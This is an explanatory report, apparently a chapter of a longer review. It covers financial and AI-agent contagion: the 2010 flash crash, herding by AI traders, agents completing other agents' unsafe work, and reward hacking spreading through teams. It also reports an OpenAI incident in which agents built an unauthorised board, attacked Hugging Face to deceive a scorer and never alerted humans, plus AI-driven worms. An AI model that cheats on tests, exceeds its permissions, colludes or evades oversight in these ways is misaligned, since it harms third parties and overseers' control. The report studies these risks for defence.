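The other proposal is to divide the system into partly separate modules, the way foresters divide forests with firebreaks. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* reports an objection from the physicist Neil Johnson, who wanted "rigorous statistical validation of any toy model or analogy" before anyone based policy on it. He asked whether people would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable and thought it essential to use what researchers had learned about network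 structure.

Johnson's objection is strongest against arguments for modules that rest on food webs alone. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the arithmetic of debt, though their model is also stylised. However, the row for two failures shows that a separated system copes worse with some of the smaller shocks, which are much more common.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash shows how fast forced and automated selling can happen. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs it. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

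At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when investors were already nervous about European debt, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few of these trades involved anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

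| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program begins to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon rises |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble's shares reach a low of $39.37 |
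| 2:47:54 | Accenture's shares trade at one cent |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, said that in the moment that triggered the pause, the E-Mini dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, normally 0.25 points, briefly widened to 6.5.

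CME Group (2010) says that traders used the five-second pause to enter, change or cancel orders, and credits the pause with the recovery. The exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. But the timing supports the claim. The original program kept selling for more than five minutes as the price rose, so the recovery came from buyers returning and not from the program stopping.

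Shares had no equivalent pause across all exchanges, and they kept falling after futures had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, but CME Group found that orders then went to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers. Many trading firms had also set their own systems to stop after a sharp fall so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm that stopped protected itself but also withdrew its offers to buy. Unlike a pause on an exchange, which stops buyers and sellers together, this may leave sellers with nobody to sell to.

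Some sell orders then reached stub quotes, placeholder offers that dealers post at prices they never expect anyone to accept, such as one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

CME Group urged regulators to abolish stub quotes and to apply the same price limits and similar brief pauses in all share markets. The exchanges soon proposed a circuit breaker for individual shares, which Compliance Week says would pause trading when a price moves by 10% or more within five minutes.

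### Why a pause could not end the crisis of 2008

The 2008 crisis included many pauses, since stock exchanges closed every night and weekend. The investment bank Lehman Brothers spent the weekend of 13 and 14 September looking for a buyer, then filed for bankruptcy on the Monday.

A pause alone could not restore the money that banks had lost. If a bank has assets worth 100, owes 95 and loses 8 on bad mortgages, it owes 3 more than it owns. The bank stays insolvent however long the pause lasts, unless someone supplies new capital. When losses across many banks exceed the spare capital of the rest, the system has passed the threshold at which it becomes fragile in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

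Panic played a large part in the crisis. Haldane and May report that many people regard hoarding as its most important feature. Banks hoarded cash by calling in their loans to each other or lending for shorter periods, and the banks that lost this funding did the same to others. Unlike losses from default, hoarding does not weaken as it spreads, and it can bring down a bank whose assets are worth more than its debts. A central bank can save such a bank by lending to it.

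Lenders, though, couldn't easily tell which banks were sound. According to Haldane and May, perhaps two thirds of the growth in banks' balance sheets over recent decades came from claims on other financial firms, so checking one bank meant checking the banks that owed it money, and then the banks that owed those banks. In 2010, by contrast, anyone who looked could see that Accenture, a large and profitable consulting firm, was worth more than one cent a share.

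A pause therefore works when the underlying value is still there, people can confirm it before trading resumes, and the pause covers every place where the selling can continue. A crash's speed is a poor guide to whether those conditions hold. The flash crash was over in half an hour and did little lasting damage, while in the much slower crisis of 2008, financial firms needed new capital from governments.

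The better protection against insolvency has to be in place before a crash. Haldane and May argue that higher capital requirements make each bank less likely to fail and less likely to bring down others if it does.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market swings, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). In June 2026, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents.

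Economists usually define herding as ignoring one's own information to copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether AI models herd by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. Each trader receives a private clue about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four large language models (AI models trained on text): two versions of Anthropic's Claude, one of Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova Pro.

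| | AI models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private clue | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in information cascades, where traders disregard their own clue | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models did ignore their clue, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

The result depended on the instructions. Other people's trades can contain useful information, and models given guidance on how to maximise profit did follow the crowd when that was profitable, though reluctantly. Labels also affected the models' decisions, very few of which were rational when a red signal meant that the asset was probably valuable and a green one meant that it probably wasn't. A bank that adapts a model for trading will probably ask it to maximise profit, so the first set of results may be too reassuring.

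The experiment also took place in calm conditions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that nobody has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress, when herding would do the most damage.

Traders can also move together without copying anyone. If a thousand funds use the same model and feed it the same news, they may all decide to sell in the same second, each following its own analysis. If that analysis is wrong, the funds have a common fault, which Hansen and Lee did not set out to measure. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, calls it plausible that similar training data will lead the agents to adopt similar strategies and crowd into the same positions, which they could then abandon all at once.

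### A simulated run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied panic more directly. In their game, 50 investors each hold a share in a fund, and 30 of them decide whether to take out their money now or wait. Anyone who leaves gets 1. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so if W investors leave, each one who stays gets

(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ,

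where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. Suppose θ is 0.6. If everyone else stays, staying pays 1.2 and is the better choice. If the other 29 leave, it pays only 0.79, and leaving is better. Both a calm outcome and a run are therefore self-consistent, and this is true for any θ from 0.5 to a little above 0.75.

Two kinds of AI took the investors' places. Q-learning programs, a simple type already common in algorithmic trading, learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. The other kind was copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers. The Q-learning programs all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Some R1 copies left while others stayed, because they reached different guesses about what the others would do despite having identical instructions.

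Anand and colleagues then added a chance that the fund would pay nothing at all, while keeping the average return the same. The language models behaved much as before. The Q-learners withdrew far too often, even when the fund was strong enough that staying was the better choice whatever others did. After a few bad outcomes they learned to leave, and they then stayed too rarely to learn that staying usually paid.

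The Q-learners were coordinated but prone to runs, while the language models were more stable but harder to predict. A regulator who knew only that a fund's investors used AI would not know which problem to expect.

### Whether AI speeds up crises or damps them

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In a crisis, every financial firm has to decide whether to run or stay, and one that stays too long may go bankrupt. AI can analyse the situation and act sooner than people, so a run that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. According to Anand and colleagues' summary of their model, reliance on common data adds to the effect, and the change from calm to crisis becomes more abrupt.

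The faster a crisis unfolds, the less time there is to respond. If a central bank needs a day to check a bank's accounts and agree a loan, it can stop a five-day run but not a five-hour one. But speed can also help prices recover, because AI that quickly recognises a price as too low can buy sooner.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that kind of stabilising effect in a simulated market, despite its title. The market had a dealer, traders who bought and sold at random, and traders run by one of three language models. As language models replaced more of the random traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. This happened with all three models, even though all the AI traders in a given run used the same one. They moved together, but they pushed the price towards the true value because they could tell how far away it was. Random traders are easy to improve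 on, so the result doesn't show that AI would steady a market of competent people.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites recent work showing that AI trading agents inherit herding and amplify it, which can make flash crashes worse. It also describes how an attack on a few agents could set off a large sell-off, as other programs and people react to small changes in the compromised agents' trading.

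AI traders could either limit a crash or deepen it. Traders who know an asset's value and have the money to hold it will buy when the price falls, and those who react to the fall itself will sell. Whether real AI traders would mostly buy or sell in a crisis depends on their instructions, their leverage and how well they can judge value at that moment. No experiment so far has tested all three together.

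*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervision after the event stops working as a way to manage risk when AI acts without human approval. The flash crash lasted half an hour, and the official report on it came out almost five months later. The paper adds that a bank may not know about flaws in the model it uses, because the developer and the firms that adapted the model don't disclose them or never found them. Several banks could then share a flaw without any of them knowing.

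Such a flaw could also defeat a circuit breaker. The five-second pause in 2010 gave traders with different methods time to reconsider the price, and enough of them decided it was too low. If most traders used copies of one model, and its estimate of the assets' value was wrong, they could all return after the pause and place the same orders.

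## Do faults spread from one AI agent to another?

In contagion, one agent's failure reaches another agent and changes its behaviour. This takes time, so people may be able to step in before the failure spreads further. A common fault, such as a flaw in a model that many traders use, affects every copy at once. Cutting the links between agents stops contagion but does not protect against a common fault.

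### The same average loss, with different worst cases

Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents and each fails on 1% of days. On average one agent fails per day, whatever the cause. The table compares agents that fail independently, agents that infect each other and agents that share a single fault. In the contagion column, each failure causes an average of 0.5 more, so only half as many failures need to start on their own to produce the same total.

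| | Independent failures | Contagion (R = 0.5) | Common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that any agent fails | 63% | 39% | 1% |
| Chance that six or more fail | 0.05% | 4% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | less than 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 |

The average failure rate is the same whether the agents share a fault or have separate ones. A manager who looked at the daily record would probably prefer the shared fault, because it causes no trouble on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day, every agent fails, including any the company kept as backups.

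Adding agents doesn't protect the company from a common fault. If 10,000 agents failed independently, between 70 and 130 would fail on almost any day, and the company could plan for that. A common fault would still stop all 10,000 on one day in 100.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It measures the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases. In its example, everyday faults cause each agent 0.15 units of harm on average, and a shared shock that strikes 3% of the time causes every agent 1 unit. In a large fleet, the everyday faults average out to 0.15. The shock occurs in three fifths of the worst cases, which adds 0.6. The total of 0.75 is about four times the average of 0.18 across all cases, and adding more agents doesn't change it.

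### How connected agents have to be

For contagion, Nagaraj and Lee use a simple network in which each agent has c links on average and a failure crosses each link with probability q. The reproduction number, which they write as β, is then c × q. With four links and a 20% chance of crossing each one, β is 0.8 and outbreaks stay small. If the chance rises to 50%, β is 2. Above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of the agents, given by

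S = 1 − e^(−βS).

| β | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents reached | close to 0 | 18% | 31% | 58% | 80% | 94% |

The 80% at β = 2 matches the saturating example in the first section, where about 800 of 1,000 targets failed.

One agent can infect another by passing on corrupted code or files, or by asking it to do something harmful and giving a plausible reason. Nagaraj and Lee add the two routes together in β = cq + c′p, where cq is the contribution from technical links, c′ is the average number of agents that each one can address, and p is the chance that a request succeeds. If technical links contribute 0.8 and persuasion contributes 0.4, a company that checks them separately will find both below the outbreak threshold of 1. Their sum is 1.2, enough for an outbreak to reach 31% of the agents.

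Adding the two numbers is correct only if an agent that was merely persuaded also spreads the technical fault. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the outcome depends on the larger number, which is 0.8 here, so the outbreak dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think addition is usually correct where agents share a workspace, because the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read.

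### Agents that finish another agent's unsafe work

Real values of q and p have to come from experiments. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an epidemic among agents in terms of rare deviation, spread and recovery. First, an agent on an ordinary task takes a forbidden shortcut. Even if the chance of this is only one in 100,000 per decision, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day has a 63% chance of at least one deviation each day. The deviation spreads if other agents receive the unsafe plan and act on it. An agent recovers when it abandons the plan, or when operators isolate or reset the agent.

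In this account, the reproduction number is the number of agents that a deviating agent passes its work to before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the plan. It doesn't depend on how often agents first deviate, so training agents to deviate less often would make outbreaks rarer but wouldn't, on its own, reduce how far each one could spread.

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested whether agents adopt another agent's unsafe behavior in 20 scenarios, including software releases, refunds and medical messages. Each agent received an ordinary task, a direct request to do something harmful, or another agent's unfinished work. A modified model with weakened safeguards had produced the unfinished work, which stopped just before the harmful action. The only new instruction was "Continue". A log that the agents could not alter recorded which harmful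 actions they carried out.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents caused harm in 0–5% of ordinary tasks and in 40–95% of tasks after exposure to unsafe work. Asking an agent directly to do harm is a poor test of whether it will pick up faults from other agents. GLM-5.3 carried out a fifth of the harmful actions when someone asked for them, but more than half of the same actions when they appeared as work in progress.

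The half-finished action seems to matter more than the reasoning before it. Wu and colleagues cut the history to its first quarter, half or three quarters. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in six of 60 runs with these shortened histories, and in all six the history still contained a complete action. DeepSeek caused no harm in its 60 shortened runs, but it also completed none of the tasks safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved, so the absence of harm is not evidence that it recognised the danger.

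Each model attempted each scenario only once under each condition. Zero failures in 20 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, so the results can't show that deviations on ordinary tasks are rare. The experiment also covered only one handover. Wu and colleagues supplied the unsafe work themselves, and no agent had to find another agent and pass the work on. They say their results do not demonstrate an autonomous cascade.

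If the measured rates held in real use, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent would have to pass its work to more than 2.5 other agents on average to push the reproduction number above 1, while a Qwen agent would have to pass its work to only slightly more than one. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating the reproduction number from a single handover. Natural messages may be less persuasive than the ones they constructed, and an agent that completes a harmful action may never pass it on.

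### Cheating that spreads through teams

Vaid (2026) comes closer to observing an outbreak in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

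When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop other agents from copying it. When the record stated that an audit had later reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that one reason is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass.

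Warnings from honest agents worked much better, if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet checked, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In another set-up, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. So agents can limit the spread of cheating as well as add to it, but their warnings lose most of their effect once an automatic check has accepted the first cheat.

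Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one programming problem, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Copying cannot account for all of this. Excluding the planted agents, each network had 191 members, so 11% is about 21 of them, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Most of the first cheaters must have started for some other reason, and a likely one is that they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In a separate experiment, only 2 of 314 agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after they saw six honest teammates fail. The faulty test was a common fault that pushed all the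 agents towards cheating, and copying added to its effect.

A planted cheat doesn't always spread. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated in 3,055 attempts, despite the planted cheater. If the 2% includes these attempts, part of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from differences between the two problems rather than the influence of neighbours. The stronger evidence for contagion comes from the smaller experiments, where Vaid changed only what the record contained.

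Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. The pattern held for the other OpenAI models and for two small open models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A model can therefore resist copying cheats, though this may depend on the set-up. Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

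Recovery is easier than these figures suggest, because most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. After the handover, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### The message boards at OpenAI

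In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It intended them to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how to deceive the test's scoring system. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

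The board grew to 53 participants in the three hours after the first message, doubling about every half hour on average. Over the next three hours the number rose only to 76. Many more agents joined after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

Only a small share of the agents in the test used the board, but those that did were very likely to join the attack. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, participation among the 533 agents then active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its "peers" were taking part.

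This looks like the high adoption rate that Wu and colleagues measured, but the agents on the board were not a random sample. Many had been looking for a way around a task that had mistakenly been made impossible. About 95% ran the same internal research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent. The faulty tasks gave many agents the same motive, the shared model gave most of them the same tendencies, and the board let them act together.

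The history of the boards also suggests a common cause. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the system the agents had used to communicate. The new tests began the next day, and within a day agents were exchanging messages again. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Similar agents with similar problems had arrived at the same solution separately, so erasing one board did little to prevent another.

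The agents occasionally restrained one another. For example, one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent alerted a human. The attack faded when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running simultaneously on 12 July, probably because of an outside process. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Because something outside the group ended the outbreak, the incident gives no evidence that the outbreak would have ended on its own.

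Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they caution that those agents made errors and might have misled them. The model they used was one of the two involved in the incident.

In a separate case, agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board and made about 13,000 edits in one week in June. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, when a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents kept going and created backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but there was one final burst on 1 and 2 July.

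### Can monitoring prevent irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee claim that no amount of monitoring can lower the risk of irreversible harm from a shared fault. Their model gives the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases. If agents take the irreversible action only during a shared shock, the formula is

F = θ × g × φ × (1 − c₃) × p/0.05.

Here θ is the size of the harm, g is the share of agents exposed to the shared fault, φ is the chance that an exposed agent takes the action during a shock, c₃ is the strength of prevention from 0 to 1, and p is the chance of a shock. The formula holds only if p is at most 5%. With θ = 1, g = 80%, φ = 50%, p = 3% and no prevention, F is 0.24. Halving the share of exposed agents lowers F to 0.12, and so does prevention that stops half of the actions. The formula doesn't include the number of agents or the amount of monitoring.

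Monitoring is missing because Nagaraj and Lee assume that it acts only after the irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost by definition from that assumption, since an alarm that sounds after an agent has deleted the only copy of a database can't bring the data back. But many monitoring systems can hold an action until a person or another program has checked it. If such a check caught 90% of the harmful actions in the example, F would fall from 0.24 to 0.024. In the model, the check would count as prevention, even though the company might use the same software and staff for it as for monitoring.

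The result is therefore about timing, and how far it applies depends on how many irreversible actions pass through a point where a check could hold them. The model includes no data on that. A bank can delay a large transfer for an hour, but a system that has to respond within a second may leave no time for a check.

The formula also covers only a single episode, so it leaves out the benefit of preventing later ones. If agents copy an irreversible act from one another, an alarm after the first case can still prevent the rest. This benefit is largest when the harm spreads from agent to agent and smallest when a shared fault affects every agent at once.

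Nagaraj and Lee state this assumption and describe their numbers as illustrative, not calibrated to any real system. They recommend limiting dependence on any one AI model before problems occur. That advice is sound if shared shocks are likely enough to make it worthwhile, but they assume that probability rather than estimate it.

### What separation and variety cost

Separating agents into groups limits how far an outbreak can spread. If β is 2, an outbreak that starts with one agent can reach 80% of a connected fleet, but only about 16% of a fleet divided into five isolated groups. An attacker who starts an outbreak in every group can still reach 80%. The next section covers such attacks, including self-spreading malware. Accidental deviations could also arise in several groups at once if the agents share a fault.

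The groups also have to actually be separate. OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated, but they found a connection anyway. Wu and colleagues examined the public set-ups for 14 kinds of agent test and found one in which two supposedly separate runs could exchange data over a default network. They suggest placing a fresh marker in one run and checking whether another run can read it. This takes little effort but can miss channels that nobody thought to test.

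A larger drawback is the loss of useful cooperation. Cheating spread through the record in Vaid's experiments, but agents can also use that kind of record to build on each other's honest work. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions but also made agents worse at working together.

Using several models protects against a fault shared by every copy of one model, but it can make smaller failures more frequent. The table divides the 100 agents equally among five models whose faults occur independently. In the last column, the company had to use less reliable models to get that variety.

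| | One model, 1% fault rate | Five models, 1% each | Five models, 2% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that at least 20 agents fail | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 300 million |

A company that can survive losing 20 agents but not 100 should accept either version of this trade, but a company that needs all its agents to work should accept neither. The tiny chances in the bottom row are correct only if the models fail independently, and models that learned from similar data may share some faults.

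Variety can slow contagion too. If a third of the agents never copied unsafe behaviour and were spread randomly through the network, a β of 1.4 would fall to 0.93 and outbreaks would die out. The resistant agents would protect the others, as vaccinated people do. But Nagaraj and Lee suspect that persuasion passes between different models more easily than technical attacks, which often depend on a particular piece of software. They also show that agents with nothing in common can fail together if they follow each other more closely under stress. If agents ignore one another in calm conditions, but in a crisis each adds half of the others' average harm to its own, the average harm doubles across the whole fleet at once. It is still a conjecture that real agents behave this way.

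Some of the easier measures leave the links between agents in place. Vaid proposes that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, so that cheating on the visible tests isn't enough to get code approved. Starting each new task with a fresh agent would remove much of the influence of earlier cheating, but it would also lose useful context. Operators can also limit which agents may send each other requests. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if 5% of agents begin with a dangerous exposure and β is 0.5, contact between agents raises that share to about 9%.

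These measures are easiest to apply when one organisation runs all the agents, because it can reset them and cut the links between them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), distinguishes this case from platforms where several organisations agree on common rules, and from open environments such as the public internet, which have no central authority. On a shared platform, an organisation needs the other members to reset their agents and cut links too, and on the open internet it may not know whose agents its own are dealing with.

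## Could AI-driven malware or runaway agents keep spreading?

Nobody can reset every computer on the open internet, so an outbreak there has to end some other way. The classic example of such an outbreak is a computer worm, a program that copies itself across a network. In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked up hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

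WannaCry and NotPetya both had a built-in limit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that a traditional worm carries a fixed list of software flaws that its author chose in advance, and it can't enter a machine that has none of them. Once owners patch those flaws, the worm runs out of targets. A patch for the flaw that both worms exploited had been available for months before either struck, but many owners had not installed it. WannaCry also contained an off switch, which a security researcher triggered by accident on its first day.

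A worm of this kind stops spreading when it runs out of vulnerable machines, and patching reduces how many there are. AI could weaken that limit by letting a worm adapt to each machine. Suppose there are ten possible flaws, each present in 5% of machines independently of the others. A worm that uses only one flaw can reach 5% of machines, and patching that flaw everywhere stops it completely. A worm that can use all ten can reach 40% of machines, and patching one flaw everywhere lowers that only to 37%.

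### What an adaptive worm did in a test network

Guan and colleagues built an adaptive worm directed by a language model and released it in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers gave every machine at least one flaw of a kind common in real company networks. The worm operated without human guidance in 15 runs of seven days each.

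On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and launched working copies of itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The copies made further copies, reaching about five generations in a typical run and seven in two runs.

A real network would usually be harder to infect than the test network, which had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection and let every machine reach every other. Many companies divide their networks so that an infected machine can contact only a few others. The results also don't show how well the worm would find a few weak machines among many secure ones. But an attacker could build a more capable worm. The researchers deliberately gave theirs no means of hiding, and its small model was far from the best available.

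Quick patching would matter more against such a worm. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm could look up published information about them, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners who take months to install a patch, as many did in 2017, would give it plenty of time.

The worm spread slowly, though, taking about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of model queries that each target required. Growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the remaining machines proved harder to enter.

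How fast such a worm would spread on a larger network depends on whether its growth is linear or exponential. Half of 33 machines in five days is about 3.3 a day, and at that rate, reaching a million machines would take about 830 years. But going from one machine to 16 or 17 in five days could also mean doubling every 30 hours, in which case reaching a million would take 25 days. The test results don't show which estimate is closer, because all the copies shared a pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied. On the internet, the worm would have to run its model on whatever GPUs it captured, so its speed could depend on how many it found.

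### How much cleaning would end an outbreak?

A worm can also spread through messages between AI agents, without exploiting a traditional software flaw. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations. In 2,250 trials across five AI models, the full attack succeeded 40% of the time on the most resistant model and 84% on the least resistant. In 90 further trials, no infected agent removed the infection by itself, even after five restarts.

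Zhang and colleagues used these rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. In their model, each agent is in contact with five others per cycle, where a cycle is one round of interaction with no set length in hours. Operators clean a fixed share of the infected agents in each cycle, but a cleaned agent can catch the infection again. The reproduction number is

R = ln(1 + k × s) / −ln(1 − c),

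where k is the number of contacts, s is the chance of infecting each one, and c is the share of infected agents that operators clean per cycle. If R is above 1, the outbreak levels off with a share 1 − 1/R of all agents infected. The 5% and 50% rows below are scenarios from the paper, and the other rows apply the same formula.

| Cleaned per cycle | R, most resistant model | Agents still infected | R, least resistant model | Agents still infected |
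|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 95% | 32 | 97% |
| 25% | 3.8 | 74% | 5.7 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 37% | 2.4 | 58% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0% | 1.4 | 27% |
| 85% | 0.6 | 0% | 0.9 | 0% |

In most of these cases, the outbreak levels off but doesn't go away. Even when operators clean half of the infected agents in every cycle, 37% to 58% of agents are infected at any time.

The cleaning rate needed to end the outbreak depends on how many contacts each infected agent infects. With the most resistant model, an agent infects two of its five contacts, so one infection becomes three, and operators have to clean more than two thirds of infected agents per cycle for the outbreak to shrink. With the least resistant model, one infection becomes 5.2, and they have to clean more than 81%.

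Fast enough cleaning ends an outbreak under Zhang and colleagues' own formula, so the formula doesn't support their general conclusion that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large one. For example, cleaning half of the infected agents is enough if each agent has only one contact per cycle and the worm succeeds at its average rate of 63%. But the formula assumes that operators can catch agents infected during the current cycle. If they always miss those, each old infection leaves at least two new ones, and no cleaning rate is high enough to end the outbreak.

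Some of the inputs are also uncertain. The figure of five contacts per cycle is an assumption. The success rates count only attacks that also ran a harmful program on the victim's computer, but some agents passed the worm on without running the program. Agents passed the worm on in 55% to 95% of trials, depending on the model. Using those figures raises the required cleaning rate to between 73% and 83%.

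The projection also assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts and run the same model. Real agents probably form clusters, so many of an infected agent's messages would go to agents that already have the worm. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, partly because people may notice the suspicious messages and step in. In one version of the attack, agents had to write the instructions again for each new victim, and the instructions became vaguer with each step. These chains of infection reached an average of three victims in a test that stopped at five.

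Protecting agents does more than cleaning infected ones because it prevents reinfection. Sandboxing, which confines an agent's actions to a sealed environment and discards the changes afterwards, stopped the worm in every trial. OpenClaw already offered it, but none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues examined had it turned on. By their formula, if operators clean half of the infected agents per cycle, they could end an outbreak by sandboxing slightly more than half of all agents if the agents run the most resistant model, or about 76% if they run the least resistant. If operators clean only 5% per cycle, those figures rise to 97% and 99%.

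### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026 defenders had to protect a large part of the internet before attackers could exploit two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) traces the problem to bugs that researchers found in 2024 but that remained unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time. In 2026 a team called Calif used AI to help develop working attacks and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The biggest web hosts received fixes privately over several months before the public release on 21 October.

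Some attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fix came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). The security company CrowdSec blocked an attempt on release day, almost three and a half hours before the fix, according to its *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026).

The number of attempts then jumped, and by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that none had succeeded, but banks in Japan still went offline because of the emergency.

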